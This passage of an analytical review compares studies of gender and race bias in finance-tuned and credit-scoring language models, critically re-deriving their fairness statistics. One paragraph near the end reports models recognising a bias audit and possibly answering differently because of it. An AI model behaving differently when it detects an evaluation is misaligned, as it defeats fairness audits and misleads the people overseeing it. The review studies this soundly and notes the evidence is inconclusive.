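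The finance-tuned models did much worse on privacy. In this test, a stranger asked for a client's personal details, such as a bank account number, and the model should have refused. When the instructions did not mention privacy, most general models answered nearly every question, as the finance-tuned models did. When the instructions hinted at privacy, the answer rate fell to 11.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and to between 18 and 77 per cent for the other general models, but the three finance-tuned models still answered between 93 and 100 per cent of the questions. An explicit mention of privacy made little difference to them either.

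Hu and colleagues attribute this to abilities lost during fine-tuning. That would fit other evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but, as with their claim about fairness, they did not test the base models. One possible explanation for both results is that Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 are little affected by parts of the prompt other than the question, including a hint about privacy or a change of gender. If so, their stability would be less useful to a lender than it appears, though it would still protect women from a direct reaction to the word "female".

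Azime and colleagues' results for FinMA are compatible with Hu and colleagues' results for Fin-R1, because the studies tested different models and one measured a difference between groups of applicants while the other measured changes in the answer for a single applicant. But evidence of this kind can't safely support both general conclusions, that financial fine-tuning may amplify bias and that it typically improves fairness.

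### Financial encoders and their general parent

Encoders such as BERT turn text into vectors (lists of numbers), which another layer can use for tasks such as classifying sentiment. In *Gender Bias of LLM in Economics*, Zhong, Chen and Liang (2024) compared two financial encoders, FinancialBERT and Yang, Uy and Huang's FinBERT, with BERT-base, which they treat as the base model for both. They also compared LLaMAFin, a seven-billion-parameter financial chat model, with two sizes of LLaMA 3.1.

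They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether a model's vectors for certain words lie closer to its vectors for male words or for female ones. For a word w, male words A and female words B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The cosine, cos, is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If "investing" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the male words and 0.30 with the female words, its association is 0.10. The test then compares a set X of stereotypically male words with a set Y of stereotypically female ones:

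d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

A positive d means the result matches the stereotype. Zhong and colleagues ran the test on 14 pairs of word sets. One pair contrasted words such as "trading" and "investing" with "saving", "budgeting" and "household finance".

Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base closely matched traditional stereotypes, with large effects, and that the two financial encoders differed significantly from it. They also report that LLaMAFin was more biased than the LLaMA 3.1 models. They suggest two causes, the loss of balanced associations during fine-tuning and stronger gender bias in financial text, but tested neither. The LLaMAFin comparison has the same flaw as Azime and colleagues' study, because LLaMAFin has 7 billion parameters and so cannot have been built on the LLaMA 3.1 models used here, which have 8 and 70 billion.

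The encoder results are better evidence that financial training changes associations with gender, but they do not show that the associations become consistently more stereotyped. The effect varied among the word sets and sometimes reversed the stereotype. Because d is scaled by the spread of the associations, it can be large even when the underlying differences in cosine similarity are tiny. Word associations are also only indirect evidence about credit decisions. Steed and colleagues' experiments with occupations suggest that a model's earlier associations may have little influence on its decisions after fine-tuning, though they matter more for a model that makes decisions from a prompt alone.

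Zhong and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that language models preserve and amplify bias. They describe a model that predicts whether a candidate is competent from the person's qualifications x and gender z, where z is 1 for men and −1 for women:

ŷ = σ(Wx + γz + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and W, γ and b are learned. The proof shows that if the data rate men as competent more often, training pushes γ upwards, so that the model favours men. This shows at most that the model carries over the bias in the data, not that it amplifies it. In Zhong and colleagues' formula, the slope of the loss with respect to γ is (ŷ − y)z for each record, where y is the label, and the slope with respect to b is ŷ − y. Training stops when both add up to zero over all the records, which can happen only if ŷ − y adds up to zero for the men and for the women separately. In this simple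 model, the average predicted probability for each gender then equals the rate in the data, so the gap between men and women is exactly the same. Amplification would have to come from something else, such as a cut-off applied to the probabilities.

### Newer comparisons with the same base model

A few studies from 2026 do compare fine-tuned models with their own base models. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to adapt TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to finance, law and healthcare, repeating each run with three random seeds. The finance training set contained 15,000 examples drawn from financial questions and answers and from sentences labelled for sentiment. Part of FinMA's training data was similar.

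Paramkusham tested for social bias with the first 100 questions of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a multiple-choice test whose questions invite a stereotyped guess. After adaptation, Gemma-2's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 and Llama 3.2's by at most 0.03 in any of the three fields. TinyLlama's rose by 0.017 to 0.08, but it started below the level of random guessing. The small sample gives an uncertainty of about 0.10 either way, and the results do not separate gender from other characteristics. They are weak evidence against a large general effect of financial fine-tuning on stereotyping, but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

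In the larger test, which measured truthfulness, finance training lowered Gemma-2's score by about 0.06 and raised Llama 3.2's by about 0.02. Paramkusham also found a scoring fault that looked like an effect of fine-tuning. After legal training, Llama 3.2 seemed to comply with 70 per cent of harmful requests because the software failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes. The true figure was about 10 per cent.

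A medical study makes a comparison similar to the one missing for Fin-R1. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning to decide how urgently patients need care. When the researchers changed patients' demographic or social details, the fine-tuned model kept its original answer in nearly 96 per cent of cases on outside examples, and the base model was less consistent. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning a Qwen model on a specialised task can increase stability, as Hu and colleagues supposed. But the medical model was trained on the same kind of decision it was tested on, whereas Liu and colleagues do not list loan records among Fin-R1's sources. MedGemma-27B, another model adapted to medicine, changed its answers often, so specialisation alone does not guarantee stability.

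Such comparisons can also mislead when the fine-tuned and base models differ in size. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), a study of job-matching models, warns that the result then measures the combined effect of size and tuning. When one model was compared with the correct base, the change in gender bias averaged over 28 professions was −0.012, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.028 to 0.002. A second model, tuned from the same base by another method, showed a change across most professions. The effect therefore depended on the method of fine-tuning as well as the data.

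Even comparing a finance-tuned model with its correct base would not show that the financial content caused a change in bias. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) fine-tuned nine small models on common-sense questions. Measured bias rose by up to about 20 per cent in the smallest models, while the larger ones stayed close to balanced. If FinMA had a larger gender gap than the first LLaMA, the cause could be the financial data or further training of any kind. Separating the two would require a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on non-financial tasks.

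Comparing finished models is useful to a lender choosing among them if the test uses the lender's own prompt and enough applicants. It can also disprove generalizations about finance-tuned models. They don't always show larger gaps than general models, since FinMA's gap on the US data was zero and Gemma's was 0.17. XuanYuan-FinX1 shows that they aren't always more stable either. But because the models differ in their bases, sizes and instruction tuning, these comparisons can't show how much of any gap financial fine-tuning caused.

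## Experiments that fine-tune models on credit records

FinMA was not trained on loan outcomes, so its results can't show what a language model learns from such data about men and women. Three other experiments trained language models on credit records and then measured gender gaps. One found a gap against women, but the researchers had not measured the base model's gap, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning caused it. In another, fine-tuning produced a gap in women's favour on a very small test set. In the largest, fine-tuning a general model on repayment records removed most of the gender gap in its answers.

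### CALM's gaps and the missing baseline

Feng and colleagues compared CALM, a credit model they fine-tuned from Llama2-chat, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on German Credit. In the table, positive numbers mean that women, or applicants labelled as foreign workers, do worse. The paper uses the opposite sign and reports CALM's equal opportunity differences as −0.121 for gender and −0.250 for foreign-worker status.

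| Model | Equal opportunity, gender | Average odds, gender | Equal opportunity, foreign workers | Average odds, foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| ChatGPT | −0.101 | −0.005 | 0.023 | −0.093 |
| GPT-4 | −0.010 | 0.156 | −0.289 | −0.040 |

These figures imply that CALM's gender gap among applicants who would default was 2 × 0.116 − 0.121 = 0.111, so CALM approved women 11 or 12 percentage points less often than men, whether or not they would repay. That looks more like a general tendency to approve fewer applicants labelled "female" than a failure to identify the creditworthy ones.

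CALM's gender gap on the German data could also be due to chance. The paper lists 300 German test records, but its accuracy figures for that dataset are all multiples of 1/200, so the models probably judged 200 people. With 200 people, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.06 to 0.30. On the card-fraud data, which has 3,145 test records, CALM's equal opportunity difference for gender had an absolute value of only 0.003.

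Feng and colleagues attribute the larger gap for foreign workers to the training data. In the German training records, applicants labelled as foreign had good credit at 0.75 times the rate of other applicants, while the ratio for gender was close to 1. The model showed its largest gap where the labels were most skewed, which is some evidence that the skew carried over from the training data.

But the evidence is weak. The old code list reverses the field for foreign workers, so most of the people labelled "foreign" were probably German. Only 37 of the dataset's 1,000 records carry the other code, which would put about seven of them in a test set of 200. In a group that small, a gap of 0.25 could easily arise by chance. The explanation also fits the gender result less well. Feng and colleagues write that CALM avoided such bias where its training data were balanced, yet both of its gender figures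 exceed their warning level of 0.1. The labels were not perfectly balanced by gender either, with a ratio of 0.90 in the full dataset, so CALM may have learned part of its gender gap from them.

These results cannot show amplification, because Feng and colleagues did not measure the gaps of the base model, Llama2-chat. ChatGPT and GPT-4 cannot serve as the baseline instead, since their gaps for foreign workers differ by 0.31. The model's bias also cannot be compared with bias in the training data, because the paper reports a ratio of good-credit rates for the data but differences in true and false positive rates for the model. It does not give the model's approval rates for men and women.

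### GPT-3.5 and a gap in women's favour

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built Fin-R1, measured the same model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a general chat model from OpenAI, on German Credit through OpenAI's service. Each record had nine features, including sex, and a label of "good" or "bad". They also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network on the same data.

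| Model | Creditworthy women approved | Creditworthy men approved | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 100.0% | 97.2% | −0.028 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples in the prompt | 45.3% | 45.0% | −0.003 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with flipped labels | 84.2% | 67.2% | −0.170 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 71.1% | 56.9% | −0.141 |
| Random forest | 61.1% | 67.2% | 0.062 |
| Neural network | 55.8% | 62.2% | 0.064 |

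The paper subtracts the men's rate from the women's, so the rise it reports, from 0.028 to 0.141, means that the gap grew in favour of women. The statistical parity difference also moved in women's favour, with the fine-tuned model approving 61.9 per cent of all women and 53.2 per cent of all men. Training on these records would be expected to favour men, because applicants labelled as women more often had bad credit. Both conventional models trained on the same records did favour men. If the result is real, fine-tuning reversed a historical disadvantage of women rather than amplifying it.

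It may well not be real. The published percentages fit a test set of 42 women and 63 men, of whom 19 and 36 were good credits. The 71.1 per cent of women then corresponds to 13.5 out of 19, so it must be an average over several runs. Liu and colleagues write that they ran every experiment five times, but the averages and spreads for the fine-tuned model match two runs exactly:

- 11 of 19 women and 18 of 36 men approved, a gap of 0.08
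- 16 of 19 women and 23 of 36 men approved, a gap of 0.20

The paper gives a spread of 0.088 for the gap, which covers only the variation between runs. The test set has so few creditworthy people that sampling error adds a standard error of about 0.13. The advantage for women is therefore only about one standard error from zero.

The base model, zero-shot GPT-3.5, was also a poor baseline because it approved 98 per cent of both men and women, which left almost no room for a gender gap. Fine-tuning made it refuse many more people, but the fine-tuned model, the random forest and the neural network all barely separated good credits from bad. On a test set where about 52 per cent were good credits, the fine-tuned model was right in about 56 per cent of cases, the random forest in 59 per cent and the neural network in 55 per cent.

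Liu and colleagues nevertheless state that fine-tuning "effectively reduces unfairness in all datasets". Their results support this much better for census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 correctly identified high-earning women far less often than high-earning men, and fine-tuning cut the gap from 0.483 to an absolute value of 0.071. It also reduced the statistical parity difference from 0.399 to 0.190. Here the base model did distinguish between people, often along stereotyped lines, and the training records contained evidence against the stereotype. Deleting sex from the prompt lowered the statistical parity difference only to 0.287, probably because the profiles still contained proxies such as "wife" and "husband".

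In a separate test without fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues put 50 solved examples in the prompt and swapped "good" and "bad" in all of them. They report that this reduced bias in every dataset, but in their German figures the gap grew from almost zero to 0.170 in women's favour. This direction is expected, because the true labels make women look like slightly worse risks and the flipped ones make them look like better risks. Flipping labels can therefore offset a bias against women, but it can also give them an advantage when there was no gap before.

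They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data with the women's records oversampled or some of the men's records removed. The advantage for creditworthy women was 0.088 with oversampling and 0.132 with removal. Neither figure differs from the 0.141 under ordinary fine-tuning by more than chance could explain.

### GPT-4o-mini and 30,000 credit-card customers

The best evidence comes from *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, on four fifths of the Taiwan credit-card records and tested them on the remaining 6,000 or so. They counted a prediction of no default as the favourable outcome. The table gives the average for the conventional models, which were logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network.

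| Model | Accuracy | Parity, gender | Opportunity, gender | Average odds, gender | Parity, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.194 | 0.124 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 82.1% | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Conventional models | 81.3% | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.053 |

All the gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether men or women did worse. Fine-tuning cut GPT-4o-mini's parity gap for gender from 0.087 to 0.013. With a test set of this size, the gap's standard error is below 0.01, so sampling alone can't explain the fall. The fine-tuned model's gap was also smaller than the gap in the labels, where women's default rate was 3.4 percentage points below men's. The fine-tuned model therefore did not amplify the size of the disparity in either the base model or the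 training data. Li and colleagues did not report a zero-shot result for Qwen2.5-7B, so its low gaps don't show what fine-tuning changed.

The fall in the opportunity gap, from 0.194 to 0.006, looks even more impressive, but the first number can't be what its name suggests. Li and colleagues also report the model's average recall, which is the mean of the share of payers it recognised (t) and the share of defaulters it recognised (d). Since 77.9 per cent of customers paid,

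(t + d) / 2 = 0.557

0.779t + 0.221d = 0.779

which gives t ≈ 0.955 and d ≈ 0.16. The model wrongly refused fewer than 5 per cent of payers. Even if all of them were men, the gap between men and women who paid could not exceed about 0.12.

A gap of 0.194 is possible among the customers who defaulted. The gap among payers would then be 2 × 0.124 − 0.194 = 0.054. Together they imply a parity gap of about 0.22 × 0.194 + 0.78 × 0.054 = 0.085, close to the reported 0.087. So the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap among creditworthy customers, was probably nearer to 0.05 than to 0.19 before fine-tuning. It then fell to either 0.006 or, if the paper reversed the groups there too, 0.028.

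Fine-tuning widened GPT-4o-mini's parity gap between age groups from 0.018 in the zero-shot setting to 0.057. This was close to the average gap of 0.053 for the conventional models, which had learned only from the table. GPT-4o-mini's gender gap also ended up close to theirs, but fine-tuning had narrowed it. A general claim that fine-tuning amplifies bias would therefore be right about age but wrong about gender, even for one model trained on the same records. Qwen2.5-7B ended up further from the conventional models on age, with a gap of only 0.022 after fine-tuning.

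Li and colleagues fine-tuned on a single split of the data and repeated only the test, three times on the same people, so another training run could give somewhat different gaps. The zero-shot figures, by contrast, average three different splits. The dataset has been public for years, so GPT-4o-mini's original training may have included some of it. The dataset also covers only cardholders, so the study did not test how a fine-tuned model would treat women whom a bank had refused.

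### Why fine-tuning had different effects in the two studies

Li and colleagues had about 24,000 records for training and 6,000 for testing, whereas Liu and colleagues had at most about 900 for training and apparently 105 for testing. If GPT-3.5 learned little about credit from so few records, its refusals after fine-tuning may have been close to arbitrary, and arbitrary refusals can easily fall unevenly on 19 women and 36 men.

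The base models also differed in how much disparity fine-tuning could correct. GPT-3.5 approved nearly everyone in the German data, so its gap could hardly shrink. GPT-4o-mini's figures imply that it predicted default for about 7 per cent of the Taiwanese customers. Since its parity gap was 8.7 points, it must have refused one sex several times as often as the other.

A model that learned each dataset's repayment labels perfectly would favour women on the Taiwanese data and men on the German data. GPT-3.5 favoured women on the German data, which is another reason to suspect chance, though earlier training against stereotypes might also have contributed.

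The composition of the test set also affects the measured gaps. Li and colleagues tested prompted models on census data, both with equal numbers of each group and label and with the natural mix. The average parity gap for sex and race was more than twice as large on the natural mix. The German test set is partly balanced, with roughly equal numbers of good and bad credits, so its gaps may not reflect those among real applicants.

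### Comparison with conventional credit models

A lender could use a conventional model instead of fine-tuning a language model. On German Credit, Feng and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.804 for a specialised system from earlier research and 0.565 for CALM, their fine-tuned language model. Approving every applicant in their test set would give an accuracy of about 0.66. On the Taiwan data, however, GPT-4o-mini slightly beat the average for conventional models after fine-tuning.

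Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned language models with conventional models that used debiasing methods, across six tasks on income, reoffending and credit. The language models were not significantly better on any fairness measure, but they predicted outcomes significantly better in 37.5 per cent of comparisons. Each fine-tuning run cost about eight dollars and took a little over an hour on average. That is cheap for a bank, but a conventional model is simpler to inspect and did about as well.

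Prompting performed worse than either. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 solved examples instead of fine-tuning it, the parity gap for gender averaged 0.037 across eight ways of choosing and labelling the examples. Average accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent, about 11 points lower than a model would score by predicting that nobody defaults.

Conventional models can also have large gaps if they are trained on biased labels. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested several on the Taiwan data. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, had a gender parity gap of 0.93 percentage points. Training it on biased labels raised the gap to 10.45 points but lowered accuracy only from 81.8 to 80.1 per cent, so a lender who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

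The small gaps that Li and colleagues found therefore depend heavily on the labels. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a language model on deliberately biased labels for the Taiwan data, but a translation experiment gives some idea of what might happen. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to translate into English from Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender. Both models used male and female forms about equally often after training on unbiased examples, but heavily reproduced stereotypes after training on stereotyped ones. In a separate test, fine-tuning on Yelp reviews tended to reduce gender bias relative to the base models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) did not make bias worse than tuning all the weights.

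A small overall gap can also hide differences between groups of men and women. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examined conventional models for predicting default in twelve configurations, all of which satisfied its formal fairness conditions. Yet a low level of education pushed the predictions towards default more strongly for men than for women. Education may predict default better among men, so this difference does not prove unfairness. But because such differences are possible, Li and colleagues' gap of 0.013 does not establish that the fine-tuned model ignored gender.

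### Debiasing the records before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also altered the training records in three ways before fine-tuning. Correlation tuning changes the data to weaken the statistical link between gender and the label. LTDD uses linear regression to find the parts of other features associated with gender, and removes them. FairMask replaces the recorded gender with values that another model generates.

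| Training records | GPT-4o-mini, parity | GPT-4o-mini, opportunity | Qwen2.5-7B, parity | Qwen2.5-7B, opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Correlation tuning | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| LTDD | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| FairMask | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

All three methods raised GPT-4o-mini's opportunity gap slightly and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. If the gap was measured among customers who paid, the standard error is about 0.006 and a rise of 0.02 or 0.03 is probably real. If it was measured among customers who defaulted, as the zero-shot gap apparently was, the standard error is about 0.026 and the rise could easily be chance.

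Qwen2.5-7B's gaps were low after LTDD mostly because the method made it approve nearly everyone, which a lender could do without a model. Its accuracy and recall imply that it predicted default for only about 2 per cent of customers and caught about 6 per cent of the actual defaulters.

Debiasing worked better where there was more bias to remove. Averaged over the six tasks, it lowered the parity gap by about 40 per cent for both models and lowered accuracy by a little over 2 per cent. On the credit data, ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the gender gap close to zero, so changing the records could do little to reduce it further.

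### Adding a fairness penalty to training

Another option is to change what training rewards. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tuned a "soft prompt", a set of 50 artificial tokens that the model reads along with each application. The model's own weights stayed fixed, so this is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, but the training procedure is similar. To the ordinary prediction loss they added a penalty for unequal treatment:

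|P(good | woman) − P(good | man)|

The penalty is zero when the model gives men and women the same average probability of being a good credit risk. Cherepanova and colleagues used the model's own zero-shot answers as training labels instead of real outcomes, so that the penalty would equalise its decisions without changing them too much.

On German Credit, the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one rose from 0.80 to 0.97 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.82 to 0.97 for Mistral 7B. Accuracy also rose, from 0.56 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Mistral. These figures are probably too favourable, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose among versions using parity measured on the test set, and reported results for versions that reached a ratio of at least 0.9 there. Some of those versions may have done so by luck.

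Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt achieved ratios of 0.95 and 0.90 without this kind of training. A penalty can reduce a gap, but it may not be needed on this dataset. It is also designed only to equalize approval rates, which may be unfair to creditworthy applicants if men and women repay at different rates.

### Approval records remain untested

Outside credit decisions, fine-tuning can widen a gender gap relative to the base model. In the job-matching experiments of *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, one fine-tuning method left gender bias almost unchanged. But knowledge distillation, which trained the same base model to imitate another model's scores, increased bias. It lowered the average gender-bias score by 0.177 (95 per cent interval 0.167 to 0.187), where a lower score means more bias.

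No credit experiment has yet shown that fine-tuning increases bias against women. But none has tested the most worrying case, which is fine-tuning on loan officers' decisions when the records identify applicants' gender. The labels in the German and Taiwan datasets record repayment, not loan officers' decisions, and the Australian approval records in CALM's training data do not identify gender.

Mortgage records could fill this gap. US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report their lending decisions. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) compared ways of debiasing conventional models using 2,067,993 applications from 2018, of which lenders refused about 134,000 (6.5 per cent). No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on such decisions and compared its gender gap before and after.

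## Tests that change only the applicant's gender or race

When a credit model approves fewer women than men, part of the gap may come from real differences in their finances. A counterfactual swap rules this out by putting the same application through the model twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. Nobody seems to have run this test on gender alone, in a credit task, before and after financial fine-tuning. Researchers have tested finance-tuned models by swapping words in financial news, and general models by swapping gender or race in loan applications.

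### What a swap isolates

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, treat a model as a function G that turns an application into an answer. They change one feature of the application and hold everything else fixed. For gender, the effect on one application is

effect = G(female, everything else) − G(male, everything else)

If the model offers the woman 5.5 per cent interest and the man 5.0 per cent, the effect of changing the gender is half a percentage point. A tester repeats this for many applications and averages the differences.

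Cook and Kazinnik set the temperature to zero, so that the same input always gives the same output and only the changed feature can explain a difference. Hu and colleagues ran their FinTrust test at a temperature of 0.8, so random variation in the output could also explain a difference.

Swapping an applicant's stated gender measures how a model responds to that label, but not how it responds to proxies for gender. If a model lowers the score of everyone who works part-time, both versions of a part-time nurse's application get the same lower score. The model passes the test, although its rule may deny loans to more women than men. The lending model that Coots and colleagues studied would also pass because it did not use gender, even though it overcharged women.

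The tester also has to decide how to signal gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, changes both the patient's sex and first name in its main test, then changes each separately. One version turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another keeps the patient female but replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, to show how much the answer depends on the particular name. The audit leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancies, in which a swap would make no medical sense. A loan application that mentions maternity leave would raise the same problem.

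*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the signal used to indicate a person's group.

A flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes in either direction, while a gap between groups is the difference in their approval rates. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* tested the general model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 12 applications only under the white name and 10 only under the Black name. The flip rate is 22/1,500, or 1.5 per cent, but the gap in approval rates is 2/1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. If all 22 changes had favoured the same group, the gap would have been 1.5 percentage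 points with the same flip rate.

### Changing gender in financial news

Hadj Kacem and colleagues ran a swap test on five finance-tuned models: two generative models, FinMA and FinGPT, and three small classifiers. They took 16,969 sentences from financial news and statements and used a program with a dictionary of paired words to produce 125,161 pairs of original and altered sentences. For example, the program changed "The CEO said he was confident" to "The CEO said she was confident". Each model labelled both sentences in a pair as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted any change of label as bias.

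| Model | Gender changed | Race changed | Body description changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 2.77% | 3.25% | 9.23% |
| FinGPT | 6.10% | 6.13% | 5.39% |
| FinBERT | 0.69% | 0.25% | 1.89% |
| DeBERTa-v3, tuned on financial news | 0.70% | 0.30% | 1.69% |
| DistilRoBERTa, tuned on financial news | 0.70% | 0.30% | 1.69% |

These figures show that changing the gender in a sentence can alter a finance-tuned model's reading of it, but they give little evidence on whether financial fine-tuning caused this. Hadj Kacem and colleagues did not test a general model, so the base models of FinMA and FinGPT might flip just as often or more. The small classifiers can't serve as the control because they have a different design and are also finance-tuned.

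The results also do not show which gender is disadvantaged, because the flip rates count changes in both directions. A label that turns from positive to negative when "he" becomes "she" would suggest a bias against women, while the reverse would suggest a bias in their favour. If half of FinMA's flips went each way, women would fare no worse than men on average.

Some of the swaps change more than gender or race. The dictionary treats "CEO" and "Assistant" as a gendered pair, but investors have good reason to react differently when a chief executive resigns than when an assistant does. The race swaps include "American" and "Chinese", and exchanging those words in a sentence about exports or tariffs changes the economic facts. A model that gave both versions of such a sentence the same label might be misreading them.

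FinGPT's rates are similar for gender, race and body, at 5 to 6 per cent. That looks more like a general sensitivity to wording than gender bias. Changing a word unrelated to any group, such as "said" to "stated", and counting how many labels flip would be a simple way to test this.

If both generative models had picked up the same stereotype from financial text, they should flip on many of the same sentence pairs. Hadj Kacem and colleagues report only nine pairs on which both flip, but more than 200 would be expected by chance if the two models' flips were unrelated. By contrast, the small classifiers DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa flip on exactly the same pairs and have identical rates in every category. This is also odd for two different models and may mean that one set of results was copied over the other.

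The study mainly aimed to find bias with fewer tests. When the researchers started with the pairs that most shifted DistilRoBERTa's probabilities, they found 73 per cent of FinMA's flips after testing 20 per cent of the pairs. Testing in this order did not help with FinGPT, so a developer cannot rely on it for an unfamiliar model.

Even a well-controlled version of this test would be indirect evidence about lending, because labeling a sentence's sentiment is not a credit decision. A sentence about a businesswoman's confidence also contains no information about her income, debts or repayment record.

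### Changing gender in loan applications

The newest gender audit in lending found a small advantage for women. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 general models from 12 developers to rate an application for a 10,000-dollar consumer loan from 0 to 100. The prompt gave the applicant's age, race and gender (for example, "a young Black woman"), broad type of citizenship and level of education. Every applicant had the same income of 50,000 dollars, credit score of 680, 5,000 dollars in savings and no late payments in five years. Each model rated all 32 combinations of the personal details ten times.

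Women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.81. Women scored higher in 16 of the 18 models, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of those. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, and applicants with a degree scored 1.54 points higher than those without one. White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight combinations of gender, race and education, at 75.87.

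A half-point difference affects a decision only if the lender's cut-off falls within it. The study also tested only one fairly sound applicant, so it can't show how the models would treat women with debts or missed payments. Chupilkin suggests training on human feedback as one possible explanation for the pattern, but did not compare models before and after that training.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, signalled gender and race only through names. They gave five recent models 12 consumer credit files, along with files for hiring and medical triage, under names typical of men and women in four racial groups. Each model rated the files one at a time, approved or refused them, and ranked them in sets of four. The 36 planned comparisons covered four groups in each of the three tasks and three judging formats. Three of these groups must be the non-white ones,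 and the fourth is presumably women. None of the comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

This result is compatible with Chupilkin's. On Vohra and Ravikiran's 1-to-5 rating scale, Chupilkin's gender gap would be about 0.02 points, which is smaller than the 0.09-point difference they considered worth ruling out, a benchmark taken from earlier work on race. A name is also a weaker signal of gender than the word "woman", and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check how well each model recognised gender from names.

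Models may also respond differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases. But they also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not necessarily a response to recognising a bias test. When the sets mixed stronger and weaker applications, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test in only 2 per cent of cases. In those mixed sets, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, which was similar to or larger than any effect of race or gender.

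An older test appears to show a larger gender effect. *MASCA* (2025) describes a credit system in which several language-model agents assess each applicant together. Changing the applicants from male to female altered 14 of 115 decisions, and accuracy fell from 65.22 to 58.26 per cent, or from 75 correct decisions to 67. Therefore, 11 of the 14 changes must have turned a correct decision into a wrong one, and the other three must have done the reverse. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

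These figures do not show whether women got fewer loans, because a wrong decision can be an unjustified approval or an unjustified refusal. When the researchers removed gender, accuracy fell again, to 51.30 per cent. *MASCA* attributes this to indirect bias from features correlated with gender. But the same features were present in the other two versions, so it seems at least as likely that the system reacts erratically to any change in its input.

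The most precise null result on gender is in the appendix of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025). They gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real US mortgage applications, each with three different credit scores, and labelled each version once "Gender: Male" and once "Gender: Female". The model approved women 0.5 percentage points more often, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.1, and offered them interest rates 0.005 percentage points lower. This comes close to ruling out any average disadvantage for women with that model and prompt.

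| Audit | Signal of gender | Models | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | "man" or "woman" | 18 general models | 0.53 points higher out of 100 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | 5 general models | No significant difference, if women were the fourth group |
| *MASCA* | Stated gender | One multi-agent system | 14 of 115 decisions changed, direction unclear |
| Bowen and colleagues | "Male" or "Female" | GPT-4 Turbo | No significant difference |

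On this evidence, recent general models respond little to an applicant's stated gender, and any effect slightly favours women. A finance-tuned model that rated women lower in the same test would be unusual. But the effect of fine-tuning should be measured against the model's own base model, which may be older or smaller than the models in these audits.

### Larger gaps by race

The same method can detect large disparities. In their main experiment, Bowen and colleagues presented each of the 1,000 mortgage applications from 2022 as a Black applicant's and as a white applicant's, with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790, which made 6,000 prompts.

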